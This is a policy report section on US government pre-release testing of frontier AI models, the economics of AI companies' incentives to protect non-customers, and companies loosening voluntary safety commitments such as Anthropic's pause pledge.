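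In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and a senior defence official had called its chief executive "a liar". Some people therefore saw the June order as retaliation. Rasser's argument does not depend on the officials' motives. The government had no trusted way to check the claim, so it had to choose between one technology company's word and another's. It also had no milder remedy ready if the claim was true.

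Rasser concludes that Congress should create an AI security review agency with legal powers designed for such emergencies, proper funding and protection against industry capture. The United States and allied countries could eventually accept each other's findings. Rasser answers the objection that companies would capture the agency by arguing that a system is already open to capture when one company's unverified report can shut down another's product.

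The June episode is strong evidence that the government needed a better procedure, but weaker evidence that it needed a new agency. CAISI already had an agreement with Anthropic and had completed dozens of evaluations. If officials could act without a formal finding from CAISI, they could also act without one from a new agency. The law governing emergency powers is therefore the more important part of the proposal, because it could require an expert finding before the government restricts a model, or very soon afterwards.

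### From voluntary review to approval

The shutdown seems to have changed what other companies understood by "voluntary". On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch in early July.

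The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what happened to its rival. Outsiders can't be sure how much the threat mattered, because OpenAI may also have agreed that a slower release was wise. But people who rarely agree with the Center reached a similar view. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, argued that the order was really creating an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, spoke of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

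### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the order's voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the benchmark secret but does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

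On 4 August officials went through the document with companies they had invited. People briefed on the meetings described some of it to reporters, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the most detail:

- It covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly.
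- It excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify, and says that it does not restrict them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix problems and gives the government little warning about dangers that arise during development.

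Open models may not stay excluded. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering whether to include open models.

Secrecy makes it harder for a voluntary scheme to attract companies, which are unlikely to join without knowing the terms. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might stay away for this reason. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a commercial head start.

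In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model, and Defense One could not establish that the programme was fully running. On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against several agencies and criticism from Protect Democracy, a campaign group. The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished a week later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). There is no sign that the White House has released it since.

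### Which government sees a model first

The missing details matter particularly to Britain. Anthropic has given UK AISI and CAISI access to its models at similar stages of development. Under the order, the US government gets a model before "other trusted partners" do. If UK AISI is one of those partners, it could have to wait up to 30 days longer than the US government. If it is not, a developer might still be able to share the model with it separately, unless the framework's confidentiality rules forbid this.

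Conner lists questions that nobody outside can answer, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. When the framework was new, the British government did not respond to several requests for comment, and the EU declined to comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

An American agency has a reason to want to test a model first, since each additional tester is another place from which the model or a newly found flaw could leak. But if the release date is fixed, testing one after the other wastes time. It also prevents two teams from working separately on the same version, when they can compare results and catch each other's mistakes. UK AISI has the larger budget, so the United States would gain from letting it start early.

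### Objections and replies

Many critics of the American system accept that government should test models but object to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that outsiders cannot check a secret evaluation, so they cannot tell a real problem with a model from an error in the test. A faulty test could lose the developer months of sales or, at least as seriously for the public, let a dangerous model through.

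Taylor wants CAISI to publish one set of evaluations while the NSA keeps its classified set. Some fear that publication would show adversaries what to evade. Taylor answers that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them because experts everywhere could examine them. The comparison only partly fits, because a good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows how it works, whereas a test loses much of its value once its questions are public. The government could avoid most of this problem by publishing its methods, error rates and some retired questions while keeping current questions secret.

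Taylor would begin the public evaluations with biological defence, child safety and ways to identify AI-made material. Taylor thinks government purchasing could then spread them if agencies asked AI suppliers for evidence from the tests. There is a precedent in the NIST programme that has validated encryption products for federal buyers since 1995. Taylor runs a company, Axiomatic AI, but the proposal is reasonable on its merits.

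The NSA's power to both set and apply the standard is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because early access is valuable and nobody can currently tell who deserves it.

The NSA is also a customer. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might not want a developer to weaken a model that is good at this, and might be slow to report software flaws it could use itself. No public evidence suggests that this conflict of interest has affected a review. The order requires the director to consult CISA, whose job is defence, but the director makes the decision.

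The benchmark also measures only cyber capability. A model that is mediocre at hacking could still give dangerous help to someone making a biological weapon, and the NSA's test would not detect this. CAISI looks for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, but a worrying result would not make a model a covered frontier model under the order. The framework reportedly refers to national security risks in general, which might cover these dangers if officials interpret it broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift in federal policy away from concerns about whether AI reflects human values and towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

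The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, adds that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if large developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the reviews are too short. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems could also attract spies. Compulsory testing would prevent large developers from opting out but increase the risk of spying, since the government would hold more of these details.

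American rules of either kind have little effect on Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two families of open Chinese models. Government can still test such models after their release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3, and use the results to prepare defences, but it cannot ask the developer to delay the release.

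Finally, a government that can hold back a model can abuse that power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access and refusing the other, delaying a competitor of a company the president's family has invested in, or demanding changes to a model's political answers before approving it. These cases are hypothetical, but the dispute with Anthropic makes the general worry reasonable. The Center concedes that the June restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But outsiders cannot tell a justified restriction from a vindictive one if the government publishes neither its rules nor its reasons.

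### Proposals for a law

Several critics therefore want Congress to write the rules. In August, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand complained of the administration's "unpredictable approach", according to Fortune (2026). They argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) that rigorous and predictable evaluation "requires a statutory framework", and that clear standards would strengthen national security by giving companies and customers more reason to build and use American models.

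Members of Congress have drafted several bills. The Congressional Research Service lists one from 2025 that would require certain models to be evaluated before release, and a 2026 draft covering security tests and transparency for frontier models. The Center for American Progress mentions two more, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems the shutdown exposed.

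The main proposals assign the testing to different bodies. OpenAI suggested in June that a strengthened CAISI should become the government's leading evaluator and measure how far AI can improve itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's proposal would also turn state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but if Congress wrote weak rules, states could not add stronger ones.

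On 30 November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, which would give more of the work to private evaluators. Rasser favors creating a new agency. Building on CAISI would be quicker, because it already has staff, agreements with five large developers and experience testing unreleased models. But a new agency could have firmer legal protection from political interference than CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter. Either agency would need far more than CAISI's current funding of $10 million a year.

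Hassabis has instead proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private regulator that oversees American stockbrokers. Frontier developers would fund it, and it would test models they volunteered up to 30 days before release. It could probably pay better salaries than a government agency and hire more quickly. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. A body that relied on voluntary submissions would also have no power to demand a model.

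The power to stop a release needs the most careful drafting. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the decision, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. Such rules would have given Anthropic a clear way to contest the June order. But courts can be slow, and some of the evidence would be classified, so a judge might have to review it in private while the model stayed switched off.

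## Whether commercial incentives reach harm to people who are not customers

New laws and agencies would matter less if AI companies already had good reason to protect people who are not their customers. Economists can explain fairly well when a company has such a reason. There is less evidence on what AI companies actually do, and much of it comes from counting their research papers.

### Why some kinds of safety pay better than others

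Askell and colleagues start with a case in which the market works well. Buyers know how dangerous each product is and pay less for dangerous ones, and nobody else gets hurt. A company that skips a worthwhile precaution therefore loses more in sales than it saves. When buyers know too little, lawsuits and safety rules can partly make up for it. Drug companies, for example, gain a lot by reaching the market first, but they don't generally compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together made carelessness expensive in older industries.

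They expected AI companies to have weaker incentives. A buyer cannot easily tell how safe a complicated model is, just as an airline passenger cannot inspect the flight software. Buyers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but waiting does not help if the first accident is a catastrophe. The developer may not know how safe its model is either, so even a well-meaning company could spend too little on safety.

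Much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the purchase. Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. A court that buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend may be satisfied with it while its biases harm the defendants. Safeguards against misuse cost money, and a company may not recover that cost if the law doesn't hold it responsible for the misuse. Microsoft asked for regulation of face recognition in 2018.

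The other problem is that safety testing takes time, and every month of it gives a rival the chance to release a new kind of system first. The first company to do so may lock in customers and get hold of scarce chips, data and researchers. Safety can also mean a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a low top speed, or no product at all. Askell and colleagues admit that being first isn't always an advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, but their argument assumes that it brings at least a moderate one.

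Seven years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar account in its discussion of market failures. It says companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and a company that invests heavily may fall behind a competitor that prioritizes speed. One of its examples is sexual images that people make of others without their consent, where the product's price does not reflect the harm to victims.

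The Grok scandal shows that harm to people who are not customers can sometimes hurt the company too. But that harm was unusually easy to see and to trace to one product. A hacking group that uses a model to write its tools may leave nothing that links its attacks to that model.

Some accidents hurt sales. Trout gives the example of chatbots making things up, which puts off banks and other cautious buyers. A company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so developers compete to solve it. Preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't reliably bring such an advantage, because customers can't see that a disaster was prevented.

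Safety research can also benefit people who didn't pay for it. If one company discovers a better way to control its models, rivals can often copy the method, so the company pays for all of the research but keeps only part of the benefit. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes the same point about preparing for AI emergencies. Preparation benefits society broadly, but the costs fall on whoever slows development, limits a release or keeps spare capacity ready.

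### When careful companies can afford to be careful

A company that would like to be careful may still cut corners because it expects its rivals to. Askell and colleagues analyse this as a game between two companies, each of which either develops AI responsibly or doesn't. One company's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only its rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. Let *p* be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival will be careful. It should then be careful if

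p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Each term in the formula corresponds to one of five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other will probably be careful (*p* is high).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful (*a* is high).
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses little if its rival turns out to be careless (*b* is not too low).
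- **Low advantage:** a careless company gains little from its rival's care (*c* is low).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both are careless (*d* is low).

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. The company should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than two-thirds. If fines for carelessness reduce *c* to 6, that chance only has to be more than one half. But if the value of winning the race raises *c* to 12, the chance would have to be more than 2, which is impossible, so the company should cut corners however much it trusts its rival.

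This is a simplification, as Askell and colleagues say. Real companies can be careful to different degrees, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the other's carelessness later. Askell and colleagues also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they recognize that the people who run companies usually also want to avoid hurting anyone.

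Even if all five conditions hold, the four payoffs still include only the companies' own gains and losses. Cooperation would stop the companies from pushing each other into more risk than they want, but it wouldn't make them count a hospital's losses from a cyberattack, except where those losses also hurt the companies. Two companies that trusted each other completely could therefore still agree on too little testing.

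### How much more safety outsiders would want

Tsoy's model of safety spending gives a rough idea of how large the shortfall could be. The calculation below is an extension that Tsoy did not make. It starts from the same formula for the amount of safety data a firm buys:

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

As before, *b* is the accident penalty and β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grows. If accidents cost outsiders eight dollars for every dollar they cost the firm, the total loss is nine times the firm's own, so a firm that counted all the harm would replace *b* with 9*b*. When β is 1, the amount of safety data a firm buys rises with the square root of the penalty, so this firm would buy three times as much.

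With the figures used earlier for Tsoy's model (bA of $1 million and data at $100 a unit), the two cases compare as follows:

| | Firm counts only its own losses | Firm counts everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 100 units | 300 units |
| Cost of the data | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Firm's accident losses | $10,000 | $3,333 |
| Outsiders' accident losses | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Total cost to everyone | $100,000 | $60,000 |

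The extra data would save outsiders about $53,000 and leave the firm about $13,000 worse off. A firm that cared only about profit would therefore not buy it, although the firm and outsiders together would gain about $40,000.

The size of the shortfall depends on β. If accidents fall slowly as data grows (β = 0.5), the firm should buy 4.3 times as much data as it does. If they fall quickly (β = 2), it should buy 2.1 times as much. The example holds the firm's sales fixed. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers and finds that counting it does not always justify more spending. A safer model lowers the firm's costs, so the firm sells more. If training can't prevent most of the accidents, the extra sales may do more harm than the training prevents.

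For national security, the example is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the same data protect customers and outsiders, so the firm provides a third of the right amount just by serving its own interests. But some safeguards do almost nothing for customers. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may even annoy customers who are biologists. If the accidents that a safeguard prevents would cost the firm nothing, *b* and *k* are both zero, and the firm would not provide the safeguard at all. Anthropic and others have built such filters anyway, so they must have had reasons that this formula leaves out, such as conscience, public opinion or fear of regulation.

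### Why liability cannot close the gap

In principle, courts could correct the shortfall by making the firm pay for outsiders' losses. It would then face the full 9*b* and choose 300 units out of self-interest. But this works only if victims can find out who was responsible, win their case and collect the money.

Compensation is hard to collect when the damage is very large. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about legal advice from AI, summarises the legal economist Steven Shavell's argument that a company that cannot pay for all the damage it might do will ignore any liability beyond its assets. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. Askell and colleagues also warned that companies might give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason.

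Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year would save the public twice what it cost, but the company would be $300 million a year better off without it. If investigators could trace only one in four such disasters to the company's model, the company's expected loss would fall to $50 million a year, or 5 per cent of the expected damage.

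Larger awards would not help, because a company with $20 billion loses the same amount whether the court orders it to pay $100 billion or $200 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy.

Trout examined whether AI companies could have paid $20 billion in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Several of the startups would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, provided the investors weren't scared off. These findings will have dated quickly because the startups were growing so fast. OpenAI's revenue, for example, rose about eighteenfold between 2022 and 2024.

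Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets are not the main reason for carelessness about catastrophes. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks the race for market share matters more. This is a guess about two people, but it is reasonable, because a startup that expects to fail if it falls behind has a more immediate worry than a lawsuit that will probably never happen.

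### What companies publish

If companies neglect outsiders, the neglect might show in the research they choose to do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical work on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and found 80 papers. They put each paper into the one topic that suited it best:

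| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal numbers) | 19 |
| Robustness (behaving well even with unusual inputs) | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Whether AI systems seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 |
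| Model organisms (building small examples of deceptive AI to study) | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback scores well because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people. They expected companies to gain little more reason to study model organisms, interacting AI systems or safety by design, so progress there might depend on governments, charities and universities. They left control of untrustworthy AI off this list, although it had no papers either.

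Research on human feedback, the topic with the most obvious commercial value, has the most papers, as the theory would predict. But this research began as work on controlling future AI, so its popularity doesn't prove a commercial motive. And 28 of the 80 papers are about interpretability or dangerous capabilities, which have much less to do with pleasing customers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader count, covering 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, the study classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. It divided credit for papers from several institutions according to the number of authors from each.

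By that measure, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities', though the companies published fewer papers overall. The companies' safety research was mostly about training models to behave well and testing them before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that arise once a model is in use, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. They found such words in 4 per cent of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6 per cent of academic ones (217 of 3,578). These are shares of all generative AI papers, not only safety papers.

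The difference between 4 and 6 per cent is small, but the gaps on individual topics are larger. About 16 of every 1,000 company papers were on factual and coding errors, compared with 8 of every 1,000 university papers. For misinformation, the figures were 5 for companies and 15 for universities. One would expect this if companies cared mostly about customers, because customers notice coding errors, while misinformation mainly hurts other people.

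Hospitals and patients use AI products, and a medical mistake could bring a lawsuit, but companies published only 6 papers per 1,000 on medical topics, compared with 15 for universities. Copyright and addictive behaviour also got little attention, although both had already led to lawsuits. If product needs alone steered research, companies would have published more on all of these topics. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a philosophy, common among AI safety researchers, that puts possible future catastrophes ahead of harms that are already happening.

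Companies may also study these problems without publishing the results. A paper on how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would help a plaintiff's lawyer, and a cure for the problem would help a rival. Strauss and colleagues recognise both motives, but they cannot tell from their count whether a company ignored the subject or studied it in secret.

Omitting unpublished work is a bigger problem for national security, where companies have good reason to keep details secret. Strauss and colleagues also exclude system cards, where companies report much of their testing for dangerous capabilities. Their published list of search words includes few terms related to attacks, such as "phishing", and none related to weapons. Delaney and colleagues cover tests for dangerous capabilities but leave out research on preventing model theft.

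The counts also have some technical weaknesses. Each paper counts once, whether it took a week or two years. A keyword search picks up papers that use AI in finance as well as papers on its dangers there, and only 18 per cent of the finance papers in Strauss and colleagues' count were about safety or reliability. Their data also lacked the full record of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, one of the most influential in the field.

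Nobody seems to have updated the company figures. The closest work from 2026, *Whose Safety?*, covers 69,290 papers from ten research conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measures how much of the research concerned safety, ethics or race, by year and by conference, so it does not update those figures.

Trout relies partly on a survey in which about 70 per cent of the machine learning experts who responded wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer people chose the strongest answer, "much more", when the question gave everyday problems such as biased decisions as examples of safety research. Trout infers that the field neglects catastrophic risks in particular. But the survey measured experts' opinions of the whole field, and they may not have known what companies were doing in private.

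Judging by the publication record, companies publish research that goes beyond their customers' immediate needs, but they also neglect some problems that affect customers. The record is too incomplete to show whether they do enough for people who are not customers.

### Whether a catastrophe would ruin the company too

A company cannot make money after a disaster that wrecks the economy or kills its staff, so it has a commercial reason to prevent one. Some people therefore think the distinction between customers and outsiders disappears when the harm is large enough. Askell and colleagues agree that a disaster that also hurts the company is not entirely an externality, but they add that the company may still give it too little weight.

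In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) test this idea with a mathematical model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither can change. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. The model ignores losses to anyone else, so if the firms slow down, they do so to protect their own profits.

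The result depends on how likely the disaster is. If the risk is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and firms that care only about profit will hold back. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is low, they race.

The risk that counts as low can be surprisingly high. In the simplest version, the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety research. The two firms then gain by slowing down together only if

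λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

- λ is the yearly rate of disaster.
- g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed.
- α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow if both race.

As an illustration, suppose profits grow by 30 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at half their top speed. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, or about a 14 per cent chance of disaster each year. At a 10 per cent chance, both firms would still expect to make more money by racing. The public has far more to lose than the firms' profits, so it would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

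Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from breaking an understanding to go slowly.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies in the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize for arriving first. It also raises the danger for all three companies but counts only the danger to itself.

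In Gan's main example, the racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the common rule that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The prize for arriving first accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference, or 44 per cent in a version where the danger at full speed is 25 per cent. Gan took several inputs from a hypothetical scenario and assumed others, so these figures are not forecasts, but they illustrate how companies could race towards a disaster that would ruin all of them. The common rule is based only on the companies' interests, so even 69 months might be too fast for everyone else.

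*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that the size of the potential catastrophe does not deter competitors from racing. Each would suffer the same loss whoever caused it, so the loss does not affect how soon each chooses to act. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, because the danger depends on the most capable AI in existence. Which model is more realistic probably depends on how far ahead the leader is. A company with a clear lead can make the world safer by waiting, but if it has several close rivals, waiting may only change who takes the risk.

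There is some historical evidence that a disaster at one company can make a whole industry more careful. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators realised that another accident anywhere could ruin all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer requires membership of the institute. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

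But the operators did this only after an accident, and under a federal regulator that could take away their licences. Their shared reputation also gave them a reason to hide damaging information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, such information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

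The argument from shared ruin therefore works best for disasters that would clearly destroy the company or its industry. Many of the dangers that concern security agencies are smaller. If criminals used a model to shut down a region's hospitals, people could die while the developer stayed in business. The Hugging Face breach did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6, even though investigators traced the breach to OpenAI's model. Commercial incentives are probably weakest for attacks of this size, which are too rare to affect most customers and too small to ruin the company.

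## Whether voluntary safety norms hold under competition

Some of AI companies' safety work goes beyond their commercial interests, and much of it depends on promises that nobody can enforce. Such promises are easy to keep when they require little sacrifice. Companies haven't had to choose between keeping a promise and falling behind a rival often enough for anyone to be confident about what they would do.

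### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against eight commitments that most of them had made in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

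The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft scored above 70 per cent. Apple, which signed a year after the others, got four points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. They did worse on the promises that matter most to national security. Only seven had published evidence of internal red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger the commitments named, or that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 or 23 per cent. The paper gives both figures, apparently because Palantir gets no points in the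 text but full marks in the table.

A company may have scored low only because it did not publish what it was doing. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a detailed account of how they protect their model weights would help someone steal them. Other scores were too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but eight of them made no models that produce either.

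The study also can't show that the promises changed companies' behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done, perhaps six months after making a commitment, and explain which of those actions they would not have taken without it.

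### The Seoul pledge and the AI Safety Index

At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they had set. METR's count of published frameworks shows how many companies published one, but not how good the frameworks were. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers quality. Seven experts used public documents and an optional company survey to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks.

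| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | Yes |

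Signing evidently did not guarantee a good framework, since Mistral signed and got an F. Four of the eight companies graded both times did worse overall in 2026, and only Meta did better. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this happened before governments had replaced the promises with anything durable.

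The grades are the reviewers' opinions, and some of the reviewers campaign for regulation. They also considered matters such as military work, so a lower overall grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke a safety promise. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains, the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The finding about pause promises is easier to check, because the companies publish their policies.

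### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with the models' growing abilities, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept what Anthropic called its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

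The version of February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations:

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
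| Every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close rival has such a model and weak safeguards, which is when Anthropic would face the most competitive pressure.

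In terms of Askell and colleagues' two-developer game, Anthropic had promised to be careful whatever its rival did, and now promises to be careful if its rival is. A conditional promise gives the rival a reason to be careful too. But it only works if each company can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's main reason was that the public's safety depends on every developer. If one paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

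Anthropic also said that its thresholds had been less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. This uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models were also more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

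An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

These are respectable reasons, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider every such promise by an AI company worthless. That goes too far, because Anthropic changed the rule openly, before the rule required it to pause, and had always said that it would revise the policy. Still, other people can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw as it becomes difficult to keep. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed and which had no exception for careless rivals.

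Smaller revisions had also loosened the policy. In 2024, Anthropic admitted to finishing a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders and from any insider working for a foreign state, both of which would concern a security agency.

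### What Anthropic did after the change

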